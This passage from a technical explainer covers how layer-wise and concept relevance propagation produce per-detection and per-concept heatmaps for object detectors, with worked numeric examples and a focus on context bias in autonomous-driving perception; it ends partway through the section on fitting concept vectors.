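# Concept-conditional heatmaps for object detectors and their use in autonomous driving

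## What does an object detector do, and why explain a single detection?

An object detector is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of detections, one for each object it finds. Each detection consists of a rectangle around the object (the bounding box), a class such as "car" or "person", and a score. Self-driving cars run detectors on their camera images to find vehicles, people and signs. A detection doesn't include the reasons for it, so an engineer who sees "person, 0.93" cannot tell whether the score was based on a face, a pair of legs, or the surfboard the person was carrying.

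Heatmaps are one attempt to explain a detection by showing how much each pixel in an image contributed to a chosen output of the network. In 2022, a group at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin introduced concept-conditional heatmaps, which divide that contribution among the features the network has learned to respond to. A surfboard's contribution to a "person" score, for example, gets its own map. The same group soon extended the method from image classifiers to object detectors.

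### From pixels to boxes

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional layer, the basic component of most detectors, slides a small block of weights (a filter) over the grid. At every position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch of image matches the filter's pattern. A simple function then suppresses negative values, and the results form a new grid called a channel, whose numbers are called activations. A layer has many filters, each producing its own channel; one layer of YOLOv6, a detector from 2022, has 512 channels. The next layer applies its own filters to all of those channels together, and the process repeats through the network.

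During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over thousands of labelled images until the predicted boxes and classes come close to the labels. The filters come to detect whatever patterns help with this, rather than patterns that a person chose. A channel in a late layer may respond to spotted fur or to vertical bars, but it is identified only by an index number, so a person has to investigate what it responds to. An activation in the first layer depends on a few neighbouring pixels, while one in a late layer depends on a large region that can include both an object and its surroundings. Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024), in *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection*, give this mixing of object and surroundings as one reason why detectors come to depend on backgrounds.

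The last layers turn channels into boxes. The first detector of the YOLO family, which Redmon, Divvala and colleagues presented in *You Only Look Once* (2015), did this in a fairly transparent way. It resized the image to 448 by 448 pixels and divided it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. For each cell the network predicted two boxes, each with four numbers for position and size and a fifth for confidence, plus one probability for each of 20 classes. That makes 98 candidate boxes and 7 × 7 × (2 × 5 + 20) = 1,470 output numbers per image. The score of a box for a class was the product

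$$\Pr(\text{class} \mid \text{object}) \times \Pr(\text{object}) \times \text{IoU}$$

where IoU, intersection over union, is the area that the predicted box shares with the true box, divided by the area that the two cover together. The network has no access to the true box when it runs on a new image, so it predicts the last two factors jointly as the confidence.

Current detectors produce far more candidates. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dense output of 8,400 candidate boxes, each with four coordinates and one score per class. With the 80 classes of MS COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, that is 705,600 numbers for one image. The network first computes each class score as a logit $z$, a raw value of any size, and a sigmoid function then converts it to a number between 0 and 1, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. A logit of 4 becomes 0.98 and a logit of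 2 becomes 0.88, so halving the logit can leave the converted score almost as high as before. For this reason, it helps to check whether a reported change refers to the logit or the converted score.

Many of the candidates sit on the same object. Most convolutional detectors remove the duplicates in a separate step called non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes other boxes of that class whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats with the best remaining box. For example, if the limit is 0.5 and two boxes on one car have an IoU of 0.7 and scores of 0.9 and 0.8, only the box with 0.9 is kept. Some newer designs don't need this step. By default, YOLO26 uses an output that Jocher and colleagues trained to give one box per object, with at most 300 detections per image. Detectors built on transformers (a kind of network best known from language models) also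 output a set of boxes directly. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then classify them.

In all these designs, every surviving box has its own class score, which an explanation method can trace back through the layers. A heatmap for a detection therefore explains the score of one box. It does not explain the deletion of competing boxes, which the detector does by sorting and comparing. If the detector missed an object altogether, there is no surviving box to start from, and the tester has to pick one from the discarded candidates.

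### Between the sensors and the planner

In a conventional self-driving system, detection belongs to the first of several modules. The systematic review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar et al., 2024) divides the software into perception, planning and prediction, and control. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, planning and prediction estimate where other road users will go and choose a path, and control steers and brakes to follow it. Detection errors affect the later modules because if a pedestrian is missing from the description, the planner has no information that would make it brake for them.

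Some companies are moving away from this arrangement. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data into steering commands, while Waymo holds that purely end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar. Waymo's design combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar in a large model, and its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists objects among the explicit intermediate outputs the company uses for safety checks while the car drives. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes end-to-end systems that keep explicit perception tasks from those that have none. A system without these tasks may produce no box or class score to explain.

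The driving literature uses "relevance" differently from relevance propagation. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) defines an object's relevance as its impact on the vehicle's driving. In relevance propagation, relevance is the share of a chosen output score attributed to a pixel or channel. A car parked behind a fence may be irrelevant to the driving while its pixels carry nearly all the relevance for the detection "car".

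### Local and global explanations

Explanations of neural networks differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one input, such as a camera image and one detection in it. A global explanation concerns the whole model, such as which features it has learned or which ones matter for a class in general. Kuznietsov and colleagues add an intermediate scope, the cohort, for explanations that cover a group of inputs.

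Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe the difference as one between "where" and "what". Their opening example is a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. The network placed three people in the groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60, but the local heatmaps for all three looked much alike and highlighted the region around the eyes. A global method could have shown that the network has channels for large irises and for wrinkles, but not which of them mattered for each face. Achtibat and colleagues combined the two approaches by ranking the channels by their relevance to a single prediction and then looking at the images in which each of those channels was most relevant. In their interpretation, large irises and round eyes led to the youngest prediction, and heavy wrinkles and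 pronounced tear sacs led to the oldest. Researchers call such combinations "glocal".

A person named the channel "large irises" based on their interpretation of the example images. The channel, its relevance and the examples come from the network.

### Why an ordinary heatmap says little about a detector

A classifier assigns one label to a whole image, so even a plain heatmap can add information by showing where the object is. A detector already draws a box around it. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, observe that heatmaps for detectors, and for segmentation networks (which label individual pixels instead of drawing boxes), typically resemble the predicted box or mask. A heatmap that marks a detected sheep is reassuring, but it adds little to the box and doesn't show which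 features of the sheep raised the score. In the paper's example from the detector YOLOv5, the two most relevant channels of one layer responded to bright fur and to a face seen from the front with ears out to either side. A shorn sheep, or one seen from behind, might show only one of these features.

Adding every contribution into one heatmap does more harm when part of the score comes from outside the object. Dreyer and colleagues show a photograph of a horse and rider at a hurdle, in which a segmentation network had marked the horse. The ordinary heatmap showed each pixel's overall relevance. When the researchers separated the contributions by channel, they found that one of the relevant channels responded to vertical bars and that its heatmap lay on the hurdle, so the network had used the hurdle to label the horse.

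In such a case, bright pixels well outside the mask of an ordinary heatmap are already a warning, but the heatmap can't show why they are bright. Where a leg crosses a bar, the relevance could come from the leg, the bar or both, and only a map for each channel separates them. The example concerns segmentation and is a single image. It shows that the method can reveal such reliance, but not how common the reliance is.

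### A channel can be active without being used

Looking inside a network takes less computation if we simply display the channels with the highest activations, but those channels may have no part in the detection being explained. In the same photograph, channels that respond to riders are active because a rider is present, whether or not they contribute to the score for "horse". Dreyer and colleagues note that the most active channels may belong to any class present in the image, or to none.

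A channel can be highly active without contributing to the score for a class. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the score for "horse" is a weighted sum of two channels. The rider channel has an activation of 10 and a weight of 0, and the fur channel has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5. The score is 10 × 0 + 2 × 1.5 = 3, and all of it comes from the fur channel, although the rider channel is five times as active. Activation measures whether a pattern is present in the image, but the pattern's contribution to a score also depends on what the later layers do with it. This differs from one output to another, so the same rider channel might have a large weight in the score for "person". In a real network, many layers lie between a channel and the score, so we can't read the weight off directly and have to use propagation rules to compute each channel's share layer by layer.

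This confusion affects detectors more than classifiers, because a street scene contains dozens of objects and each of them activates channels. An explanation of one detection has to leave out activations caused by neighbouring objects.

Relevance reflects what the network uses better than activation does, but it is still a calculated quantity. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn against treating a feature's importance in an explanation as causation, since one can often alter "important" features without changing the prediction. Intervening on the network is the way to test whether a channel with high relevance drives a detection.

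### Context bias

The hurdle is an example of context, the surroundings in which an object appears. A detector has context bias when it relies on surroundings that accompany an object in the training data but do not define that object.

Suppose a detector's training images show nearly every cyclist on a red-painted cycle lane. Because red paint predicts cyclists well in those images, the detector may learn to use it when scoring "cyclist". It would do well on city streets, but on an unpainted country road it would miss a cyclist in plain view, and on an empty red lane it might report a cyclist. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, call these two situations object-without-context and context-without-object. In their experiments, image classifiers often failed to recognise a keyboard when no monitor was nearby. Similarly, when Son and colleagues blacked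 out the road in a simulated street scene, a detector lost most of the cars it had found before.

Son and colleagues also suggest why driving data might encourage the problem. Roads fill far more pixels than cars do, and they look simple and similar across images, so a network can learn "road" sooner and more easily than "car" and then rely on the road to detect cars. This argument is based on how training works and seems plausible, though the effect would be hard to isolate in a real network.

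A detector can benefit from context. Redmon and colleagues listed YOLO's use of the whole image among its strengths. YOLO mistook background for objects less than half as often as Fast R-CNN, a leading detector of the time, and they attributed Fast R-CNN's errors to its narrower view. People, too, recognise a blurred shape on a distant road as a car partly because it is on a road. Shetty and colleagues describe the sensible goal as a model that uses available context but can still recognise the object without it. So a heatmap with relevance on the road surface does not by itself show that a detector is biased, because the detector might still recognise the object without the road.

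### Two claims to test

One claim for concept-conditional heatmaps is that they make detectors more transparent. Dreyer and colleagues write that people gain significantly more insight from them than from ordinary heatmaps. The sheep and horse examples illustrate this claim, but a few well-chosen pictures cannot establish how much insight people gain. Transparency is also broader than insight. Kuznietsov and colleagues treat it as the product of several measures, including documentation, standards, risk assessment and explanation. They note that developers need transparency to debug a model and regulators need it to audit one, so a map that helps a developer might not help a regulator.

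The other claim is that the heatmaps help to reduce bias, but Dreyer and colleagues claim only to reveal context bias. A heatmap doesn't change the network. To reduce the bias, someone has to retrain the detector on different images or alter its channels, then show that it relies less on the background and finds objects at least as well as before.

Both claims are also harder to support for driving, because the two detectors in Dreyer and colleagues' study were trained on MS COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. The study's only model trained on street scenes was a segmentation network.

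## How is a relevance map computed for one detection?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score of a detection among the pixels of the image. It starts from that one number and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it splits the relevance among the units below in proportion to their contributions. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced LRP for image classifiers in 2015, and Dreyer and colleagues build their concept-conditional heatmaps on it.

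The main alternative is to hide parts of the image, run the detector again and record how the score changes. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) takes this approach. It doesn't need the network's weights, so it would work even on a detector that a carmaker buys without access to its internals. However, it needs a great many runs, and Dreyer and colleagues put the time at minutes per image, compared with seconds for their own method. LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass, an advantage that the survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) also stresses, but it requires access to every weight and activation in the network.

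### From the score back to the pixels

The detector first processes the image as usual while the LRP software stores all the activations. The tester then chooses an output, such as the "person" score of one box, and its value becomes the starting relevance.

Call a single number in a layer a unit. Suppose unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, and unit $i$ in the layer below feeds into it. The contribution of $i$ to $j$, written $z_{ij}$, is the activation of $i$ multiplied by the weight that connects the two. The sum of all contributions to $j$ is $z_j$. LRP passes to $i$ the share

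$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

A unit usually feeds into many units above it, so its own relevance is the sum of what it receives from all of them:

$$R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

These two steps repeat layer by layer until the relevance reaches the image. The shares of each $R_j$ add up to $R_j$, so the total relevance stays the same from one layer to the next. This property, called conservation, lets us read relevance as a share of the score.

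Here is a network small enough to work through by hand. An image has three pixels, $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, each with the value 1. The detector has drawn a "person" box around $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $p_3$ lies outside it. Two channels, each reduced to one number, feed the score:

$$A = 2p_1 + p_2 = 3$$

$$B = p_2 + 3p_3 = 4$$

$$\text{score} = A + 0.5B = 5$$

The starting relevance is 5. Channel A contributed 3 to the score and channel B contributed 0.5 × 4 = 2, so A receives 3 and B receives 2, even though B is more active.

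Next, A passes on its 3. Two thirds of its activation came from $p_1$ and one third from $p_2$, so they receive 2 and 1. A quarter of B's activation came from $p_2$ and three quarters from $p_3$, so B's relevance of 2 splits into 0.5 and 1.5. The pixels end up with

$$R_{p_1} = 2, \qquad R_{p_2} = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, \qquad R_{p_3} = 1.5$$

which add up to 5 again. Of the "person" score, 30% came from a pixel outside the box. The ordinary heatmap shows only these three totals, though the calculation has already produced a relevance for each channel, which is what the concept-conditional version uses.

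In this example, a pixel's relevance equals the drop in the score when we set that pixel to 0. Setting $p_3$ to 0 lowers B to 1 and the score to 3.5, a drop of 1.5. The two quantities match because this network only multiplies by constants and adds. They can differ in real networks, which also replace negative values with zero and add constants called biases. Suppose a channel computes $p_1 + p_2 - 1$ and replaces a negative result with 0. When both pixels are 1, the channel's activation is 1. Setting either pixel to 0 lowers the activation to 0, a drop of 1, but LRP gives each pixel only half of the channel's relevance if it ignores the bias when dividing that relevance.

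If it instead counts the constant as a contributor, each pixel receives 1 and the constant receives −1. The layer's total relevance stays the same, but the pixels together hold twice as much as the channel had. Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, therefore describe a constant total in every layer as the ideal case.

A colour image has three numbers per pixel, and each receives its own relevance. Adding the three relevances gives one value per pixel, as in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), and the software converts these values to colours to make the heatmap.

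### Rules for contributions that cancel

All the contributions in the three-pixel example were positive. In a trained network, some features raise a unit's value while others lower it, and the simple formula can then assign relevances much larger in magnitude than the unit's own. Suppose a unit has relevance 1 and receives contributions of +3 and −2. They sum to 1, so the formula assigns relevances of 3 and −2, which still total 1. If the contributions were +3 and −2.99, the relevances would be 300 and −299.

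Researchers have therefore proposed modified rules. Dreyer and colleagues use four of them, shown below with their results for contributions of +3 and −2. A superscript plus means that negative values count as zero, and $n$ is the number of units that feed into $j$.

| Rule | Relevance passed from $j$ to $i$ | For +3 | For −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | $\dfrac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j$ | 3 | −2 |
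| Gamma, with $\gamma = 0.25$ | $\dfrac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{z_j + \gamma \sum_i z_{ij}^+} R_j$ | 2.14 | −1.14 |
| Z-plus | $\dfrac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_i z_{ij}^+} R_j$ | 1 | 0 |
| Flat | $\dfrac{1}{n} R_j$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator to keep it from being zero. With a typical value of 0.000001, the results are almost the same as with the simple formula, and Dreyer and colleagues note that the maps of deep networks are noisy. A larger epsilon reduces the noise but loses some relevance. With an epsilon of 1, our two contributions would receive 1.5 and −1, so half of the relevance would be lost.

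The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. For +3, the numerator is 3 + 0.25 × 3 = 3.75 and the denominator is 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, which gives 2.14. The negative contribution gets −2 / 1.75 = −1.14. The total is still 1, but both values are smaller in magnitude than they would be without the extra weight. The rule can fail when $z_j$ is negative. If the contributions are +2 and −2.5, then $z_j$ is −0.5 and the added term is +0.5, so the denominator is zero. Dreyer and colleagues avoid this with a version that gives the extra weight to negative contributions whenever $z_j$ is negative, which makes the denominator in this example −0.5 − 0.625 = −1.125.

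As gamma grows without limit, the gamma rule turns into the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions. Another rule, alpha-beta, distributes positive and negative contributions separately, with weights that add up to 1. When the positive weight is 1 and the negative weight is 0, it is identical to z-plus, and several of the papers below use z-plus under the name alpha-beta.

The flat rule ignores both weights and activations and divides the relevance equally among the inputs. It would be useless throughout a network, but Dreyer and colleagues apply it to the first layer, where the simple formula can never give relevance to a pixel with the value 0, because such a pixel contributes nothing. Which pixels have that value depends on how the engineers prepared the images. In raw data they are the black pixels, such as those of a tyre, but after the common step of subtracting the average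 colour, they are the pixels of average colour. The flat rule removes this dependence. It also blurs the map slightly, since a filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours spreads its relevance evenly over 27 numbers.

Dreyer and colleagues use z-plus in all the other convolutional layers to make the heatmaps readable, but use gamma for their YOLOv6 pictures. If the starting score is positive, a z-plus map contains only positive relevance, so it shows what supported "person" but not what counted against it. For example, if part of a pedestrian looks like a lamp post to the network and lowers the score, the map does not show that reduction.

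Many researchers mix rules, using epsilon near the output and a more stable rule such as z-plus further down. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019) found that mixing rules represented the model's reasoning better and located objects more precisely. Motzkus and colleagues, who work at the car-parts supplier Continental, used such a mix for two detectors. They note that the advice comes from work on classifiers and that there is no established best practice for detectors. Two maps of the same detection can therefore differ only because of the rules used, which makes a map hard to interpret unless its makers report their rules. Experiments are needed to determine which rule comes closest to what the network uses.

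### Choosing where to start

A classifier has one score per class, so the starting point is obvious. A detector has a score for every class in every candidate box. L-CRP, Dreyer and colleagues' extension of concept relevance propagation to detectors and segmentation networks, starts from a single one of them. For box $k$ and class $y$, the relevance at the output is

$$R_{(b,c)} = \begin{cases} f_{(b,c)}(x) & \text{if } b = k \text{ and } c = y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

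where $f_{(b,c)}(x)$ is the score for class $c$ in box $b$ when the detector processes image $x$. In a detector with 8,400 candidate boxes and 80 classes, this sets 671,999 of the 672,000 class scores to zero, along with all the box coordinates.

The zeros exclude channels that contribute only to the scores of neighbouring objects. A bus next to a cyclist can still appear in the cyclist's map if it contributed to the cyclist's score, and a tester would want to see that reliance.

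For a single box, the size of the starting value does not affect the pattern of the relevance map. Every rule multiplies the incoming relevance by a fixed fraction, so doubling the starting value doubles the whole map. Starting from a logit of 4 or from 1 therefore produces the same picture on a relative colour scale. The relative sizes of the starting values do matter when many outputs start together, as in segmentation, where each pixel has its own score. The 2022 version of Dreyer and colleagues' paper starts from 1 at every pixel assigned to the chosen class, while the published version starts from each pixel's output score, so confident pixels count for more.

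*Heatmap-based Explanation of YOLOv5 Object Detection with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Karasmanoglou, Antonakakis and Zervakis, 2022) starts from a class instead of a box. Its code takes an image and a class name, such as "person", and produces one map for all the people in the image. LRP is additive in its starting relevance, so this map is the sum of the maps for the separate boxes. If the starting relevance is the logits and two pedestrians have logits of 5 and 1, the first supplies five sixths of the total relevance. A bright patch of pavement in the combined map could have supported either detection.

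This is a reasonable choice for a question about the whole image, for example whether the network uses faces to find people at all. Motzkus and colleagues offer both starting points. For a whole image, they skip non-maximum suppression, set negative outputs to zero so that these don't cancel part of the positive relevance, and scale the rest to between 0 and 1. Because they skip suppression, a car with ten overlapping candidate boxes is counted ten times in the map. For selected objects, they build a mask that keeps only the chosen boxes or classes. The mask can keep a single detection, which is what a tester needs to find out why the detector reported one particular pedestrian.

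### Why "dog" and not "cat"

Even when a relevance map is computed for a single box, it may depend little on the class. Tsunakawa, Kameya and colleagues (2019), in *Contrastive Relevance Propagation for Interpreting Predictions by a Single-Shot Object Detector*, computed two LRP maps for an image of a dog, one starting from the predicted class, "dog", and the other from "cat". The two maps looked almost the same. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, had reported the same weakness of LRP in classifiers. Such overlap is understandable, because fur, ears and legs support both classes and the z-plus rule discards evidence against either.

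Tsunakawa and colleagues at Meijo University and DENSO, a Japanese car-parts supplier, proposed subtracting what the classes have in common. They called their method contrastive relevance propagation (CRP). This report uses CRP only for concept relevance propagation, a later and unrelated method.

The method starts with a relevance of 1 for the target class and uses the z-plus rule to pass it to the feature layer just below the class scores. It does the same for every other class. In that layer, it subtracts the average relevance for the other classes from the relevance for the target, then passes the difference down to the pixels.

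We can try this on the three-pixel example by adding a class "car" with the score 0.1A + 0.3B = 1.5. Starting from 1, "person" gives 0.6 to channel A and 0.4 to channel B. "Car" gives 0.2 to A and 0.8 to B. The differences are +0.4 for A and −0.4 for B, and passing them down gives

$$R_{p_1} = 0.27, \qquad R_{p_2} = 0.03, \qquad R_{p_3} = -0.30$$

In the ordinary map, $p_3$ accounted for 30% of the "person" score, but in the contrastive map its relevance is negative because it supports "car" more than "person". Both results are correct, since the ordinary map divides up the "person" score while the contrastive map shows what favours "person" over the alternatives. The contrastive values add up to zero, which fits Tsunakawa and colleagues' observation that their relevances spread almost symmetrically around zero.

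The contrastive version is useful for analysing why a detector confused two classes. In one of their examples, the detector had labelled a dog as a sheep, and they made separate maps for "dog" and "sheep" to compare what had supported each label. The contrastive version is less suited to finding context bias. Surroundings that support many classes about equally will cancel in the subtraction, so the map could show little relevance in the background even if every score depends on it. Dreyer and colleagues' starting point keeps this shared support in the map, but therefore also shows features that don't distinguish one class from another.

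### What a class-score map leaves out

A relevance map for a class score does not explain where the detector placed the box. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) argues that an explanation of a detection needs to cover both this location and the class the detector assigned. The location could matter a good deal in driving, because later software may use the point where the box meets the road to estimate a pedestrian's distance. An error in the box's bottom edge would then change the estimate even when the class is right.

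A relevance map can also start from the box coordinates, since the network outputs those too. Tsunakawa and colleagues did this with SSD, a detector that begins with preset boxes and predicts how far to shift and stretch each one. They gave a relevance of 1 to one of the four adjustments (horizontal centre, vertical centre, width or height) and passed it back through the network. An adjustment can be negative, for example a shift to the left, so they used contributions with the same sign as the adjustment. For the dog labelled as a sheep, whose box the detector had also moved up and to the left and made too large, they produced a map for each of the four adjustments.

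Other methods that start from box coordinates use gradients, which measure how much an output would change if an activation changed slightly. *ODAM* (2023) shows separate heatmaps for the class score and for the top edge of the box. *YOLO – You only look 10647 times* (2022) takes the maps for one box's width or height output and averages them over 15 images of people. Dreyer and colleagues' formula for detectors covers only class scores.

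Like the first YOLO, some later detectors multiply the class probability by a separate confidence. YOLOv3, for instance, outputs four coordinates, one objectness score and 80 class probabilities per box. A box with a "person" probability of 0.95 and an objectness of 0.2 has a combined score of 0.19. The map for "person" would explain the 0.95, even though the box was discarded because of its low objectness.

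For a missed object, the tester can start from a discarded candidate near the pedestrian, but the z-plus rule then gives misleading results. Suppose the candidate's "person" score is 0.1, which corresponds to a logit of −2.2, the sum of +3 from the legs and −5.2 from a shadow. The simple formula returns these two contributions. The z-plus rule gives −2.2 to the legs and 0 to the shadow, so the feature that supported "person" appears with a minus sign and the feature that prevented the detection does not appear. For missed objects, epsilon or the version of gamma for negative values is the better choice, even if the map is noisier.

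Non-maximum suppression can also delete a high-scoring box around a real object. Suppose two pedestrians are walking side by side, and their boxes overlap at an IoU of 0.6 and have scores of 0.9 and 0.8. With an IoU limit of 0.5, the detector deletes the second pedestrian's box, yet a relevance map for that box would look like the map of any successful detection. An engineer has to look at the list of candidate boxes to find the cause.

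### Preparing a real detector

The rules above assume layers that multiply, add and then cut off negative values. Detectors contain other components, so researchers first rewrite the network in a simpler form, a step they call canonization. The rewritten network gives the same output for every image, but LRP divides that output differently.

Batch normalisation is the most common case. It is a step that rescales each channel during training to keep its values in a convenient range. Once training is over, it subtracts a fixed mean $\mu$, divides by a fixed spread $\sigma$, multiplies by a learned scale $s$ and adds a learned shift $t$. Applied to a convolution with weights $w$ and input $x$, this gives

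$$s\,\frac{wx - \mu}{\sigma} + t = \frac{sw}{\sigma}\,x + \left(t - \frac{s\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary layer with new weights and a new constant, so one layer can replace the two.

The replacement matters because the learned scale can be negative. Suppose a convolution receives contributions of +3 and −2, which sum to 1, and the normalisation multiplies the sum by −1 and adds 4, giving an output of 3. The −2 raised this output and the +3 lowered it, but the z-plus rule, applied to the convolution alone, gives all the relevance to the +3. In the merged layer the contributions become −3 and +2, so the rule gives the relevance to the input that raised the output. Dreyer and colleagues merge batch normalisation into the preceding layer in all their networks. They apply the epsilon rule to a few normalisation steps in YOLOv6 that have no neighbouring layer to merge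 with.

Both YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 contain blocks in which data runs along parallel branches whose outputs the network adds up. LRP software typically reuses the routines that compute gradients, and these pass a full copy of the incoming value to every branch of a sum. If a sum has a relevance of 4, each of two branches would get 4 and the total would double. *Visual Explanation Generation for Road Damage Classification by Using Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, by Iida, Otsuki and colleagues, describes this double counting in a network used to find cracks in road surfaces. Dreyer and colleagues prevent it by inserting a separate component for each sum, which splits the relevance in proportion to what each branch contributed. If the branches contributed 6 and 2, they would receive 3 and 1 of the relevance of 4.

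In the first block of YOLOv6, they merge the parallel paths into a single convolution. They leave the other blocks unmerged, and many of their YOLOv6 examples come from a layer that is one path of such a block. A channel's relevance in that layer covers only what passed through that path, while the parallel path may carry similar information. In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty with a three-branch network. They tested its concepts only in the layers after the branches join, because they considered it unclear how to evaluate concepts in parallel layers.

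Their network, PIDNet, labels flooded areas in drone images, and it contains a component that none of the usual rules cover. At some points it multiplies two branches instead of adding them:

$$y = x \cdot \sigma(g)$$

Here $x$ is a signal, and $\sigma(g)$ is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal gets through. A product has no separate contributions that add up to the result, so the proportional formula has nothing to divide. Heydari and colleagues adopted a rule from earlier work on LSTMs, a type of network for sequences, and assign everything to the signal:

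$$R_x = R_y, \qquad R_g = 0$$

If the signal is 4 and the gate is 0.5, the output $y$ is 2, and its relevance of 2 passes entirely to the signal. The rationale is that the gate only adjusts the signal, and the relevance of $y$ already includes this adjustment because a half-closed gate halves the output. The rule preserves the total relevance and lets it reach the image through all of these components.

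A map made with the gate rule could also make a network look less dependent on context than it is. If a gate opens only when the surrounding pixels look like water, the signal's contribution to the output depends completely on those pixels, but they receive no relevance through the gate. Changing the background and running the network again would expose the dependence. The same study also explains a YOLOv6 car detector, but only PIDNet needed the gate rule.

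## How can a tester ask about a concept chosen in advance?

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), the method behind concept-conditional heatmaps, produces a separate map for each channel. With these channel-based maps, a person has to work out what each channel responds to. A safety tester often has a narrower question, such as whether the detector uses wheels to find cars. Searching hundreds of channels for "wheel" is slow, and there may be no single channel for it. Motzkus and colleagues developed global-to-local Concept Attribution (glCA) for such questions. The tester supplies labelled examples of wheels, and glCA produces a heatmap of the part of a detection's relevance that matches them.

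### From labelled examples to a heatmap

The tester first chooses a layer and fits a concept vector, which has one number per channel and describes how the layer's activations differ when the concept is present. A vector for "wheel" might have large positive entries for channels that respond to circles and dark rubber, and a negative entry for a channel that responds to leaves.

LRP then runs from the chosen output down to that layer, where every channel has a relevance at each position. glCA projects these relevances onto the concept vector:

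$$R_{CAV} = R \cdot v$$

Here $R$ is the relevance at the layer and $v$ is the concept vector. The usual LRP rules pass the result on to the pixels.

The product $R \cdot v$ is a single number at each position, whereas LRP needs a number for every channel to continue. A standard projection onto a vector of length 1 supplies these by multiplying the single number by the vector again, which gives $(R \cdot v)\,v$. In the three-pixel network from earlier, channel A had a relevance of 3 and channel B had 2. Suppose the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). Then

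$$R \cdot v = 0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 2 = 3.4$$

so A receives 0.6 × 3.4 = 2.04 and B receives 0.8 × 3.4 = 2.72. Passing these down gives

$$R_{p_1} = 1.36, \qquad R_{p_2} = 1.36, \qquad R_{p_3} = 2.04$$

The total is now 4.76 instead of 5, so the projection does not conserve relevance. Motzkus and colleagues consider this reasonable because they regard the projection as a filter that removes information unrelated to the concept. But the projection can also add relevance. The relevance of $p_3$ rises from 1.5 in the ordinary map to 2.04 in this one, which covers only a single concept.

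Negative entries can have the opposite effect. With the vector (−0.6, 0.8), the product is −0.2, and $p_3$ gets −0.12. Channel B has the vector's largest entry and supplied 40% of the score, but the concept map is nearly blank because channel A's relevance cancels channel B's.

A glCA map can therefore show where concept-related relevance lies, but the tester can't use it to conclude that wheels account for, say, 30% of a "car" score. Maps for related concepts also overlap. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) found a cosine similarity of 0.86 between its vectors for "wheel" and "bicycle" in an image classifier, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Adding the two maps would count much of the relevance twice.

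Channel-based maps avoid both problems. Motzkus and colleagues describe CRP as the special case in which the vector has a 1 for one channel and 0 for all others. With the vector (1, 0), channel A keeps its relevance of 3 and channel B's relevance becomes 0.

### One detection, several or the whole image

The starting relevance determines which detections a glCA map covers, as it does for an ordinary LRP map. In an image with two cars and a bicycle, a map for the whole input can show whether the detector uses wheels anywhere. Starting from the "car" boxes leaves out the bicycle's score, and starting from a single car's box can show whether the detector uses wheels for that car.

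Motzkus and colleagues illustrate these options with the concept "wheel" in SSD. The ordinary LRP map highlighted whole objects, while the glCA maps concentrated on the wheels at every scope.

### Three ways to fit the vector

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The tester collects images that contain the concept and random images that don't, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations $a$. The classifier learns weights $w$, which form the CAV, and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot a + b$ is positive for images with the concept and negative for the rest. The method takes little labelling, and Kim and colleagues ran some of their experiments with 30 images per concept from a search engine.

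A classifier trained this way will use anything that helps it separate the two sets. Suppose wheels raise channel 1 by 1 and have no effect on channel 2, while bright sunlight raises both equally. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 separates the sets best because it cancels out the sunlight. The vector therefore points along (1, −1), even though wheels don't affect channel 2.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed the pattern-based vector (PatCAV) to avoid this. For labels that only record whether the concept is present, it reduces to the difference between two averages:

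$$v = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

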